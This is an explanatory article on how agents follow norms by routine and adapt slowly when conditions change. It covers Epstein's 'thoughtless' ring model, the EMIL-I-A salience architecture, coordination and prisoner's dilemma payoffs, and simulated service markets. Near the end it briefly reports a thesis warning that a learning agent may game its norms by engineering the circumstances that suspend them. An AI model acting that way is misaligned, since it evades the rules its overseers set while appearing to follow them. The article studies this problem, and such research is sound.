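# Routine norm-following after the environment changes: slow adaptation, harmful conventions and exploitation

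## What is routine compliance, and how can a change in the environment defeat it?

Routine compliance means following a norm without considering, on that occasion, whether to follow it. A driver who brakes at a red light while thinking about dinner complies by routine. So does a computer program that grants every request from its peers because it has always granted them. The habit saves the effort of deciding each time, and it usually does little harm while circumstances stay the same. Problems arise when circumstances change and the agent (the person or program following the norm) carries on as before.

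A norm is a way of behaving that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. They often approve of those who comply and punish those who do not. Norms forbid stealing and breaking promises. They also govern how close to stand in conversation, an example from *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Some norms are conventions, which each agent has reason to follow as long as most others do. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis, which held that a convention perpetuates itself because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Lewis also required that some other regularity could have done the same job. For example, if everyone drove on the left, everyone would want to drive on the left.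 A norm of cleaning a shared bathroom works differently, since a flatmate who expects all the others to clean may still prefer to skip a turn.

The opposite of routine is deliberation, which means weighing the advantages and disadvantages of the available actions before choosing one. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, describe how deliberation gives way to routine. A driver approaching a red light considers that running it would save time but might bring a fine, and decides to stop. After reaching the same decision at enough lights, the driver brakes without deliberating.

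*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) treats a rule like the driver's as the stored result of earlier deliberation, which takes little effort to apply but is reliable only while certain facts about the world stay the same. The researchers tested this trade-off on language models with 240 short cases, one of which concerns whether an AI agent may open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot reach. In half the cases the usual rule gave the right answer; in the other half, breaking it would have benefited everyone concerned. Models told to find and apply the relevant rule wrote short answers and did very well on the ordinary cases, but their accuracy was low on the unusual ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation between the people affected were nearly perfect on both, but wrote the most text. The researchers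 had set the correct answers by asking what such a negotiation would yield, which gave this method an advantage. The unusual cases were also unusual from the outset, so the experiment did not directly test what happens when a familiar situation changes.

### Valuing a norm is not the same as following it automatically

Internalization is the process by which an agent comes to follow a norm for its own sake rather than for reward or out of fear of punishment. A child who says "thank you" because a parent insists may grow into an adult who says it to strangers, even though no parent will ever know. Internalization is distinct from automatic compliance, although the most deeply internalized compliance is automatic. The modeller Joshua Epstein came close to equating the two when he described internalizing a norm as learning not to think about it.

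A person can internalize a norm without following it automatically, and can follow a norm automatically without internalizing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on normative cognition treats automatic versus controlled processing and intrinsic versus instrumental motivation as separate dimensions. It gives the example of a diner who feels the pull of a norm to tip 20 percent, considers the money, and leaves no tip. That diner has internalized the norm but still weighs it. Andrighetto's driver is close to the reverse case, having first stopped at red lights for fear of a fine and later out of habit, without ever needing to value traffic law for its own sake. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, goes further and defines internalized compliance as the agent reasoning about its rules within each decision.

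An artificial agent can make the separation exact. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that watch others, estimate how likely it is that a given norm is in force, and charge themselves an internal cost for breaking it. For a single norm the rule is roughly

value of breaking the norm = ordinary reward − *p* × *C*,

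where *p* is the agent's estimate that the norm holds and *C* is the internal cost. Such an agent needs no outside punishment to comply, yet it plans before it acts. Take some invented numbers. If complying costs 2 units of effort and *C* is 3, the agent complies whenever *p* is above two thirds. Raise the effort to 4 and it stops at once, because *p* × *C* can never exceed 3. An agent that complies by routine would not have noticed the rise.

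But if *C* is 10, the planning agent keeps complying at the higher price whenever *p* exceeds 0.4. Strong attachment to a norm can make compliance as persistent as habit does. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that groups of their agents settled on many norms that served no function. They suspect this happened because of the internal costs, which help stabilize inefficient and even harmful norms. So thoughtlessness is only one possible explanation when an agent keeps following a bad norm.

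Unlike deliberate compliance, routine compliance has to be interrupted before an agent can change course. Andrighetto and colleagues ask how a driver who stops at red lights by habit manages to drive on when a policeman waves the traffic through. They answer with an agent architecture called EMIL-I-A, which lets agents suspend a routine and go back to deliberating. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan recommend a similar approach for future systems, which would follow learned rules by default in familiar situations and adjust in new ones. In both approaches, the agent first has to detect that its situation is new.

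### How a norm becomes obsolete

An obsolete norm is one that no longer brings the benefit it once did, whether it is now useless or harmful. Suppose the agents in a network each offer a service, such as storage or computing time, and need services from the others. Their norm is "always share when asked". While capacity is ample, the norm works well because each request uses little of it and everyone gets served. Then capacity shrinks until a provider can serve only three clients properly, and each further client slows the service for all. A provider that accepts ten clients now serves all ten too slowly to be of use. The agents would do better if each provider stopped at three clients, but the old norm requires them to accept a fourth.

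Here the payoffs have changed and the complying agent's own results get worse, but this is a poor signal. An agent in the network encounters the shortage when it requests a service, not when it grants one, so nothing links the bad result to its habit of granting requests. It must also distinguish a lasting change from a run of bad luck. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarizes, argues that people keep a learned norm as a "default rule" until it becomes clear that, on average, the disadvantages of upholding it significantly outweigh the benefits. An average takes time to change, and norms on this account are "sluggish".

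A norm can also fail because other agents change their behaviour, even if the task and its rewards stay the same. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a community with strict norms of honesty that a large group of thieves joins. Over time, people stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves. In the network, the newcomers would be agents that request services but never provide any. An agent can detect this change by counting the refusals around it. Some artificial agents keep such a count as salience, a running estimate from 0 to 1 of how active and important a norm is in the group. Salience can fall without any deliberation about costs and benefits. It helps much less when the payoffs have changed but everyone still complies by routine, because each agent sees its neighbours comply and infers that the norm is still strong.

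Sometimes an authority replaces the rule, as when a government moves traffic to the other side of the road or the network's administrator caps every provider at three clients. An announcement of the change is a very clear signal, provided that it reaches the agents. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, observe that many systems of artificial agents assume that norms are fixed and that every newcomer is told them instantly. Without those assumptions, agents must work out the current norms some other way or risk breaking them unwittingly. Oren and Meneguzzi's method infers norms from what other agents do. Its basic version cannot learn the norms when some of those agents violate them, though an extension can. Apparent violations are common during a transition, when half the group follows the new rule and half follows the old one.

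The hardest change to detect is one that begins to harm third parties. Suppose the network's traffic starts to clog a connection that outsiders depend on. The provider and client are both as well off as before, and none of the results they record has changed. The complying agent receives no signal unless the outsiders complain or somebody with power acts for them. Even if a signal about harm to others arrives, it may not change behaviour, as experiments on gift-giving suggest. In *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017), small gifts strongly swayed the people who received them, even though the recipients understood what the giver was after. The working-paper version adds that this held in particular when a third party bore the cost. Those recipients knew what they were doing, so the experiments are not evidence of routine compliance.

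*A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) proposes conditions that should prompt an agent in a multi-agent system (MAS) to ask for a new norm. They include a conflict caused by complying, repeatedly concluding that violation is the rational choice, and the prospect of a norm that would bring a better outcome. Any agent can run into a conflict, but a routine complier won't repeatedly conclude that violation is rational because it no longer calculates whether to comply.

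### Three losses and two games

The simplest kind of loss comes from adaptation lag, the time between a change that makes a norm obsolete and the moment an agent or group stops following it. If an agent loses 2 units per round by following an obsolete norm and takes 50 rounds to stop, it loses 100 units in total. This can happen to an agent on its own. Levine and colleagues mention an "emergency vehicles only" sign that loses its point once the emergency is over. A motorist who keeps taking the long way round after that loses time, whatever other motorists do. Careful agents lag too, because evidence takes time to gather, but routine compliance lengthens the lag by the time the agent spends not looking for evidence.

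The other two losses depend on how agents' choices interact, and simple games represent them well. In Lewis's basic coordination game, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents it, two players each choose between two options and receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, so neither option is better. Raising the payoff for the match that is not the current convention to 2 represents a convention that has gone bad. In the network, the old rule is to accept every request and the new rule is to stop at three clients. Agents shun anyone who breaks the rule they follow. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other agent.

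| Coordination game | Other keeps old rule | Other adopts new rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps old rule** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent adopts new rule** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. If everyone else keeps the old rule, an agent that switches falls from 1 to 0, even though each would earn 2 if they all switched. An agent that expects a share *p* of its partners to switch earns 2*p* by switching and 1 − *p* by staying, so it should switch only if *p* is above one third. Even an agent that deliberates carefully will therefore keep the old rule if it expects less than a third of its partners to switch.

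The second loss occurs when a harmful convention persists. Bicchieri points out that inefficiency alone does not end such norms. Her example is corruption, which can bring a society to the brink of collapse and still survive. People may also hide their discontent. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes large populations that dislike the status quo but keep quiet because they think they would lose too much by speaking up or trying to change anything.

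Exploitation arises in a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chooses to share or refuse, and the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 stand for its best, second-best, third-best and worst outcomes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent refuses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Refusing gives an agent a payoff 1 higher than sharing, whatever the other agent does, so the only equilibrium is for both to refuse, although both would prefer that both share. A non-complier is an agent that breaks a norm while benefiting from the compliance of others. When it meets an agent that shares by routine, it collects 3 every round and the sharer gets 0. Deliberation would help the sharer here, since refusing in return would raise its payoff to 1, whereas a lone agent that deliberated in the coordination game would have gained nothing.

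Bicchieri argues that an established norm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game for those who believe that others follow it and expect the same of them. For them, mutual sharing becomes the best outcome, and refusing a partner who shares drops from best to third. The change lasts only as long as the belief. One network can therefore contain both games, and an agent unsure whether its partner follows the norm does not know which one it is in. Punishment can support the expectations behind the norm, and in the network it would deter agents that take without giving. But if agents punish every refusal, they also punish the first provider that turns away a fourth client because it has no room.

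## How does an agent learn to stop thinking about a norm?

Epstein (1999), in *Learning To Be Thoughtless*, built a simulation in which agents learn both which norm to follow and how much to think about it. He noted that he drives to work on the right without considering the left, and eats his salad with a fork just as automatically. If he had to survey other drivers every day to find out which side to use, he would get little else done. But he found this thoughtlessness frightening when the entrenched norm is discrimination. The journal version, *Learning to Be Thoughtless* (2001), added the sentence "Once a norm is entrenched, we conform thoughtlessly" to the abstract.

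The simulation places 190 agents at fixed positions on a ring. Each has a norm, either L (drive on the left) or R (drive on the right), and a sampling radius, which is the number of neighbours it consults on each side. Epstein uses the radius to measure how much an agent thinks. This is narrower than deliberation, since agents only count what their neighbours do and never weigh a norm's benefits and drawbacks.

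When its turn comes, an agent with radius *r* goes through four steps:

1. It computes *F*(*r*), the share of R drivers among its *r* neighbours to the left and *r* to the right, and then *F*(*r* + 1), the share in a sample one place wider on each side.
2. If the two shares differ by more than a tolerance of 0.05, it raises its radius by 1.
3. If they do not, it computes *F*(*r* − 1). When that share is within 0.05 of *F*(*r*), it lowers its radius by 1, though never below 1. Otherwise it leaves the radius alone.
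4. It adopts the norm that most agents within the updated radius follow.

Epstein calls these agents "lazy statisticians". They trust larger samples more than smaller ones, so they look further when a wider sample gives a different answer. When it gives the same answer, they try a smaller sample.

The fourth step comes from the economist Peyton Young, who imagined a coachman deciding which side of the road to take. The coachman recalls the carriages he knows about, predicts that the next one will do what most of them did, and does the same. This is the best reply to his evidence if the payoff is 1 for matching and 0 for not matching. In Young's model, every coachman consults a sample of the same fixed size. Epstein let the sample size depend on what the agent finds.

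The results also depend on the level of noise and on how the program selects agents. Noise is the probability, set by Epstein, that an agent picks a norm at random instead of following the majority. In each cycle, the program makes 190 random draws, returning each agent to the pool after its turn. An agent therefore updates once per cycle on average, but about 37 percent of agents get no turn in any given cycle.

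### Six runs of the ring

In the first run, every agent starts with the L norm, there is no noise, and the radii start at random values between 1 and 50. Every wider sample looks the same as the narrower one, so every agent keeps lowering its radius until it reaches 1. An agent that starts at 50 needs 49 updates, which take about 49 cycles.

Epstein chose the high starting radii to show how strong the effect is, but part of the decline would happen whether or not an agent's neighbours agreed. Widening the sample from *r* to *r* + 1 adds two agents. Even if everyone in the old sample drives on the left and both new agents drive on the right, the share of R drivers changes by only 2/(2*r* + 2), or 1/(*r* + 1). At a radius of 19 that is exactly 0.05, which the agent treats as no difference. From 20 upward an agent therefore always lowers its radius, whatever its neighbours are doing. Only the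 decline from 19 to 1 is evidence that a uniform norm stops agents thinking.

The second run starts with random norms. The ring quickly settles into alternating blocks of L and R drivers. Radii fall to 1 inside each block but stay higher near the borders. An L driver one place back from a border has its nearest R driver two places away. At radius 1 it sees no R drivers, but at radius 2 one of its four neighbours is an R driver, a share of 0.25, so it expands. Radius 3 would raise the share to 0.33, so it expands again. At radius 3, expanding further would raise the share by only 0.04, while shrinking would lower it by 0.08, so the radius stays at 3. The driver keeps checking six neighbours, and it keeps driving on the left because four of the six do.

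Epstein wanted the third run to resemble a social revolution. His example is smoking on aeroplanes and in restaurants, which people did without much thought in the 1960s and now avoid with just as little thought. He let the ring settle into blocks, then raised the noise to its maximum at cycle 130 and switched it off ten cycles later. A new pattern of blocks formed, in which agents that had followed L without thinking before the shock now followed R without thinking, and vice versa.

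Agents can therefore learn to follow a new norm without thinking as easily as they did the old one. But they lost their old norms because noise overrode their choices for ten cycles, not because they discovered that a norm had gone bad, and the new norms were no better. The run shows how routine re-forms after an upheaval, but not how long agents would have taken to abandon the old norms on their own, because they had no reason to.

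With moderate noise, the ring can change its norms without any outside shock. At a noise level of 0.15, an island of R drivers appeared in L territory at around cycle 500 and vanished about 150 cycles later. At 0.30 the patterns were more elaborate, and islands of both kinds appeared and disappeared. Epstein describes these as punctuated equilibria, meaning long stable periods that end abruptly. Noise also keeps agents inside the blocks a little more alert. Half of all random choices agree with the local norm, so at 0.15 about 7.5 percent of the agents in an L block are driving on the right at any moment. An agent at radius 1 surveys four neighbours and has roughly a one in four chance of finding at least one who is driving on the right.

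In the sixth run Epstein set the noise to its maximum throughout, so that all the agents chose at random, but the radii, which measure how much the agents think, did not climb to their highest values. The radius rule explains why. In a random population any fair-sized sample is about half L and half R. Half the time, the next pair of neighbours consists of one of each and changes nothing. A pair of the same kind moves an even split by 0.5/(*r* + 1), which exceeds 0.05 only while the radius is below 9. The radius therefore tends to climb while it is small and to stall at around 9, on a ring where it could pass 90. The agent stops looking further because a larger sample would give it nearly the same split. Epstein left open how much randomness would produce the most thought.

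He used the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's sequence of chance events) for all six runs, so they are illustrations, not averages. The radii would shrink under a uniform norm with any seed because this follows from the rules, but the timing and size of the islands might change.

### What an agent with a narrow view can still notice

At every update, an agent whose radius has fallen to 1 still compares its two immediate neighbours with its four nearest. If one of those four drives on the other side and the other three comply, the share of R drivers in the two samples differs by 0.25, and the agent widens its radius. Agents three or more places away are outside both samples, so all of them could switch sides without affecting its radius as long as the nearest four stayed the same.

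A wide radius has the opposite weakness. The agent sees far, but each neighbour counts for less. Suppose that everyone within the current radius drives on the left and that a single R driver stands at the edge of the wider sample:

| Current radius | Agents in the wider sample | Change in the share of R drivers | Does the agent widen its view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 0.10 | Yes |
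| 8 | 18 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 9 | 20 | 0.05 | No |
| 19 | 40 | 0.025 | No |

At radius 9 or more, the agent ignores a lone dissenter. This cutoff depends on the tolerance, which Epstein chose. With a tolerance of 0.025, an agent would respond to a lone dissenter at any radius up to 18, and with 0.25 it would ignore one even at radius 1.

What an agent notices also depends on how attentive it already was. Suppose a ring of L drivers contains one R driver who never changes. An agent seven places away whose radius is shrinking from 15 will stop at 7, because dropping to 6 would remove the R driver from its sample and change the share of L drivers by 0.07. An agent at the same distance on the other side whose radius has already reached 1 will stay at 1 indefinitely and won't detect the R driver.

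Attention also returns slowly, because the radius can grow by only one step per update. Suppose that five adjacent agents still drive on the left after everyone else on the ring has switched to the right, and that all five have a radius of 1. The agent next to the middle one has L drivers on both sides. At its first update, it finds one R driver in the sample of four and raises its radius to 2. At its second, it raises its radius to 3, where L drivers still outnumber R drivers by four to two. At its third, it reaches a radius of 4 and sees an even split. At its fourth, it reaches a radius of 5, counts six R drivers against four L drivers, and changes sides. An agent that had kept a radius of 5 throughout would have switched at its first update. The middle agent of the five takes even longer, because it sees only L drivers and will not start to widen its radius until the group around it starts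 to shrink.

This delay of about three cycles is small, but it arises in the most favourable case, where the evidence is other agents' visible behaviour and nearly all of it supports the same norm. An agent can also notice dissent without changing its norm. In the second run, the L driver near the border notices R drivers at every update, but its majority rule keeps it on the left.

### What the ring leaves out

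Xenitidou and Elsenbroich, in *Construct Validity and Theoretical Embeddedness of Agent-based Models of Normative Behaviour*, compare the assumptions of Epstein's model with experiments in social psychology. The assumptions they list include that agents adopt the majority's norm automatically and that nobody enforces it. They find some support for him in research on situational norms, which suggests that entering a familiar setting, such as a library, can bring on the usual behaviour without conscious thought. But they criticize him for treating conformity as if it implied thoughtlessness, a complaint that others had already made about mainstream experimental social psychology. Andrighetto and colleagues likewise deny that an agent that has internalized a norm must be mindless. Xenitidou and Elsenbroich add that people come to conform gradually, whereas Epstein's agents switch from one norm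 to the other in a single step.

The lack of enforcement matters most for obsolete norms. Disapproval and punishment can sustain a norm after people have begun to doubt it, but an agent on the ring risks only losing the payoff for matching its neighbors. The model may therefore make norms look easier to abandon than they are. The objection about sudden switching applies less to attention, which Epstein made change gradually.

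A ring is also an unusual social world, since each agent has only two immediate neighbours. To let researchers check whether thoughtlessness depends on the ring's shape, Nisar (2014), in *Thoughtless conformity and spread of norms in an artificial society (Grid Model)*, moved Epstein's rules to a 33-by-33 grid whose opposite edges join, with 1,089 agents that look in all directions. Nisar's description gives no results, but a uniform norm must still shrink every radius to 1, because a wider sample of identical neighbours is no different from a narrow one. The grid would, however, change which dissenters an agent detects. If an agent samples the full square of cells around it, a radius of 1 covers 8 neighbours and a radius of 2 covers 24. A lone dissenter two cells away would then shift the share by 1/24, or about 0.04, and an agent at radius 1 with a tolerance of 0.05 would ignore it, although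 the same agent on the ring would react to a dissenter at that distance.

Epstein motivates the model by the effort that norms save, but its agents lose nothing by surveying more neighbours and gain nothing by surveying fewer. An agent with a radius of 50 surveys 102 neighbours to complete an update, and one with a radius of 1 surveys 4. The radius falls because the third step lowers it whenever a smaller sample gives the same answer. The model therefore shows how many observations routine spares an agent, but not whether the saving is worth seeing fewer neighbours.

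The payoffs also never change. Matching on the left is always worth as much as matching on the right, so the ring can never be stuck with the worse of the two. An individual agent can be out of step because its neighbours have switched, but a norm that everyone follows cannot become obsolete. Epstein notes that matching the majority and giving the best reply coincide only while the payoffs are symmetric. If one convention came to have a higher payoff, his agents would be badly equipped to respond, because they observe norms and never results. In the storage network, an agent built this way would go on granting every request for as long as its neighbours did, however slow the service had become.

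## How long does an artificial agent keep a norm that no longer fits?

Unlike Epstein's agents, an agent that records its own results can eventually find out that a norm no longer works well. Its adaptation lag can include the time it takes to notice that something has changed, to start deliberating about the norm again, and to find another way to behave.

In the storage network, a provider notices the shortage when its clients complain. It reconsiders the norm when it stops granting requests automatically and considers whether to grant the next one. It finds a replacement when it settles on a limit of three clients. Some agents skip part of this process. An agent that deliberates over every request has no routine to interrupt, and one that already knows the new rule can adopt it as soon as it gives up the old one.

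### An agent that learns from its own results

Noticing is the easiest delay to calculate. Suppose an agent keeps a running estimate of what a norm is worth to it and corrects the estimate after each trial:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × latest result.

The learning rate *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher rate gives more weight to recent results. If the norm has yielded a reward of 1 for so long that the estimate is 1, and the reward then drops to 0, the estimate after *t* more trials is (1 − *a*)^*t*. An agent that has already learned that an alternative yields 0.5 switches once the estimate falls below 0.5, which takes 7 trials at *a* = 0.1 and 69 at *a* = 0.01. Each of those trials yields 0.5 less than the alternative would have.

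When a norm deteriorates only partly, the agent takes longer to notice but loses less in total:

| New value of the norm | Trials before switching, *a* = 0.1 | Total loss | Trials before switching, *a* = 0.01 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 69 | 34.5 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 2.75 | 110 | 27.5 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 1.8 | 179 | 17.9 |

The fast learner does better in every row, but it is easier to mislead. Seven consecutive bad results would make it abandon a norm that still works, while the slow learner would keep the norm through 68. If results vary independently around a steady average with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(*a*/(2 − *a*)), or about 0.23 for the fast learner and 0.07 for the slow one. Which learner does better overall depends on how noisy the results are and how often the environment changes, and a designer may not know either in advance.

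The calculation also assumes that the agent knows what the alternative is worth. A change that spoils a norm can make a formerly poor alternative good, as the shortage did for turning away a fourth client. Suppose the norm's value falls from 1 to 0.5 while the alternative's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent's estimate of the norm settles at 0.5, still above its outdated estimate of 0.2 for the alternative, so it keeps following the norm. It can correct the outdated estimate only by trying the alternative. At *a* = 0.1, it needs seven tries to raise that estimate above 0.5. If it experiments once in every 100 trials, this takes about 700 trials, so nearly all of the lag comes from finding a replacement.

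If the norm still gives the agent a reward of 1 each time while harming outsiders, the estimate stays at 1. A higher learning rate makes no difference, because the reward never differs from the estimate.

### How EMIL-I-A turns a routine on and off

The simple learner evaluates the norm on every trial, so it never has to resume deliberating. EMIL-I-A, Andrighetto and colleagues' architecture, stops evaluating a norm once compliance has become routine. They built it partly to answer Epstein, who had remarked that when he went upstairs to dress after his morning coffee, he never considered spending the day as a nudist. They replied that internalized norms still compete with a person's other goals. Someone may run outside half dressed if the house is on fire, and most people will lie when the truth would do more damage.

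An EMIL-I-A agent starts out deliberating. It estimates how likely others are to punish a violation and complies if the probability exceeds its tolerance for risk, which the designers set at 30 percent. In a later and more detailed version of the architecture, compliance becomes routine when two conditions hold:

1. The norm's salience stands at 1, its maximum.
2. The agent's calculation has produced the same decision ten times in a row. A different decision resets the count.

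From then on the agent complies without calculating, although it continues to update the norm's salience. It gives up the routine only when two further conditions hold:

1. The norm's salience has fallen to 0.
2. Another norm for the same situation has a higher salience.

The designers made the conditions this strict so that an agent would not keep switching between two norms of similar salience. They also called for laboratory experiments to test the conditions.

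The gap between the two thresholds delays the point at which the agent drops its routine. Suppose a norm's salience falls by 0.02 per step. If the agent dropped its routine as soon as salience went below 0.9, it would do so after 6 steps. Under the actual rule, it takes 50 steps, or longer if salience recovers along the way.

Under this rule, a useless norm survives as long as it has no rival. Suppose providers in the network announce every transfer to a directory that nobody reads any more, and no other norm about announcements exists. The agents would go on announcing even if the salience of announcing stayed at 0 forever.

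The designers may not have intended to require a rival norm. Elsewhere in the same account, they describe a single threshold below which a norm stops being internalized, without mentioning a rival. The original description by Andrighetto and colleagues also has only "a certain threshold". Their experiments involved only a norm of cooperation, and some agents returned to deliberating about it, which they could not have done if a rival were required. Anyone who builds an EMIL-I-A agent therefore has to choose between two rules that produce very different lags.

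Even when an EMIL-I-A agent resumes deliberating, it works out whether others are likely to punish a violation but has no step for checking whether the norm still serves a purpose. If other agents keep punishing violations of an obsolete norm, a fully deliberating agent keeps complying with it.

### What keeps salience high

Since the agent drops a norm only after its salience has fallen, the lag depends on what moves salience. EMIL-I-A distinguishes punishment, which merely imposes a cost on the violator, from a sanction, which also conveys that the violator has broken a norm. The weights are as follows:

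| What the agent does or observes | Effect on salience |
|---|---|
| Its own compliance | +0.99 |
| Its own violation | −0.99 |
| A neighbour's compliance | +0.33 |
| A violation that nobody punishes | −0.66 |
| A punishment | +0.33 |
| A sanction | +0.99 |
| An explicit reminder of the norm | +0.99 |

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, print the formula that combines them. In words, it is

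new salience = old salience + (own act + sum of the weighted cues) ÷ (number of neighbours × φ),

where φ is a constant that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula refers to the benefit that the norm brings. An agent learns about a change only if the change alters what it or its neighbours do.

The agent's own behaviour is one of the cues, so routine compliance helps to sustain itself. The strength of this effect depends on whether the other cues are counts, such as four violators, or shares, such as 40 percent of neighbours. Villatoro and colleagues count occurrences. The later version of EMIL-I-A defines the cues as shares, although the explanation of its formula again mentions occurrences.

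Take an agent that complies and has *k* neighbours, of whom *D* violate the norm unpunished while the rest comply. If the cues are counts, the sum in the formula is

0.99 + 0.33 × (*k* − *D*) − 0.66 × *D*,

which is negative only when *D* is greater than 1 + *k*/3. An agent with ten neighbours needs to see five unpunished violators before the norm's salience falls, and one with 99 neighbours needs to see 35. An agent with two neighbours needs both of them to violate the norm. If it has only one neighbour, salience rises even when that neighbour violates the norm every time, because 0.99 outweighs 0.66.

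If the cues are shares, that last result holds for every agent. Even if every neighbour breaks the norm and nobody punishes them, the sum is 0.99 − 0.66 = 0.33, which is still positive, so the norm's salience would never fall for an agent that complies at every step. In the experiments by Andrighetto and colleagues, agents acted at every step and some eventually abandoned the routine, which suggests that the cues are counts. Even with counts, agents with few connections should keep old norms longest. The later experiments placed most agents in a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few.

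Early departures from an obsolete norm can reinforce it if they are sanctioned, though unsanctioned departures weaken it. When a provider turns away a fourth client and another agent sanctions it for refusing, each neighbour that observes the sanction adds 0.99 to the sum for "always share", three times what it would have added for an act of compliance.

Villatoro and colleagues consider this persistence useful and call it "a sort of inertia" that makes an agent slower to switch to a strategy with a higher payoff. It helps when enforcement lapses but the norm is still worth having. In one experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues, 100 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and punishment became impossible at step 600. The internalizing agents had taken about 600 steps to form their routine. They then kept it longer in populations with more of them and fewer self-interested agents, because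 the norm's salience fell more slowly when there were fewer violations.

The same mechanism would also keep an obsolete norm in place. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that a population of only internalizers would not be ideal, because internalizers need some agents of other kinds to prompt them to deliberate again.

### Changing the market under the agents

EMIL-I-A's designers later tested how it adapts to change in a simulated market for services, which works much like the storage network. Fifty agents could follow norm 1, "always share when asked", or norm 2, under which they shared only while they had the capacity to provide good service. All the agents knew both norms from the start, each with a salience of 0.9. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, and the published results are averages of 25 runs.

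A client that received poor service could punish or sanction its provider, which gave providers the signal they lack in the storage network. A sanction raised the salience of norm 2, so the client's bad result could change the provider's behaviour even though the provider had lost nothing by sharing.

In one experiment, clients insisted on good service throughout. Capacity was unlimited for the first 2,000 steps, and norm 1 became established. Capacity then dropped to 20 clients per service and shrank steadily towards 1. Agents slowly began to replace norm 1 with norm 2 only after about step 8,000.

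"Always share" was probably still a good norm for much of those 6,000 steps, so the full period is not a measure of rigidity. If capacity declined evenly until the end of the run, a provider could still serve about 13 clients well at step 8000, and capacity would not have fallen to 3 until about step 18,100. The lag starts when sharing with everyone begins to degrade the service, which depends on how many clients a typical provider had at once.

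Another of the designers' experiments suggests that entrenchment explains only part of the remaining delay. In this experiment, capacity was limited to 3 and clients wanted good service from the start, so agents had no established routine to unlearn. Yet norm 2 generally failed to reach a majority of agents. The designers explain that as long as capacity suffices, an agent that provides good service complies with both norms, which keeps the salience of norm 1 high. The agents were slow partly because the evidence did not distinguish the two norms, a problem that an agent with no routines would also face.

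A sudden change is easier to interpret. The designers called their most demanding test the Complex Loop:

| Step | What changed | Norm that agents then internalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited capacity, clients want good service | Norm 1 |
| 2000 | Capacity drops to 3 | Norm 2 |
| 5000 | Clients begin to accept poor service | Norm 1 |
| 15,000 | Clients want good service again | Norm 2 |

The agents adapted to each change. After the change at step 2000, they switched before the next one at step 5000, so that lag was at most 3,000 steps. Measuring how much of it came from routine would require running the same sequence with agents that track salience in the same way but deliberate at every step. The designers instead compared EMIL-I-A with purely self-interested agents, which differ from it in much more than routine.

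These agents also found a replacement easily because they knew norm 2 from the beginning. When no agent in the Complex Loop knew the norms at the start, none ever recognized either of them. It was enough for 10 percent of the population to know them. In the version by Villatoro and colleagues, an agent recognizes a norm only after it has received at least two messages stating it and observed ten actions that comply with it or defend it. A new norm therefore needs supporters before most agents can consider it.

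*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that populations tend to keep established norms, because sanctions promote compliance and each sanction makes further sanctions seem normal. It infers that only collective action can change a norm. The Complex Loop is a partial counterexample, since its agents changed norms without any joint decision. But the change depended on dissatisfied clients, who already knew the alternative and sanctioned providers for ignoring it.

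### Emergencies

Some situations call for breaking a norm once without abandoning it. A driver with a green light should stop for an ambulance and obey green lights as usual afterwards. EMIL-I-A handles such cases by giving each type of emergency its own salience. When an emergency arises, the agent compares this salience with the norm's and acts on the higher one. It can therefore break a norm whose salience is still above 0.

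The designers illustrate the test with a scientist who discovers, the day before a deadline, that some calculations need rerunning. The scientist's colleagues own the necessary computers and normally handle requests in order of arrival, but they let this one jump the queue if they recognize the emergency. In the market simulation, agents broke their norm in response to urgent requests.

They could do so because each request was explicitly marked with its urgency, and the designers had decided beforehand how much weight to give it. This removes the delay in noticing a change. The mechanism would not respond to a change that carries no such mark, such as an unannounced drop in capacity.

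When an agent justifiably broke a norm in an emergency, onlookers recorded an unpunished violation, so the norm's salience fell. Rare emergencies did no lasting harm, but frequent ones could make agents start deliberating about the norm again. That might help if exceptions are frequent because the norm has become obsolete. But it is harmful if the norm is sound and the emergencies are real, because the agents cannot tell a good reason for breaking a norm from a loss of interest in it.

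An agent that represents the reasons for exceptions might avoid this confusion. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, pairs an agent that learns by trial and error with advisers that argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can suspend the norm and another can reinstate it. The thesis also warns of "norm avoidance", in which the agent learns to game its norms. For example, an agent could bring about the circumstances that suspend an inconvenient norm.

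### A traffic norm that changed faster than it formed

A second simulation tested a norm under changing conditions, with agents that never stop evaluating it. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) uses a framework called Cha to simulate a crossroads where vehicles learn who should give way. When two vehicles are about to enter the same space, each chooses to go or stop. If both go, they collide and each loses 6. If one goes and the other stops, the first gains 5 and the second loses an amount that rises with the time it has waited, up to 6.

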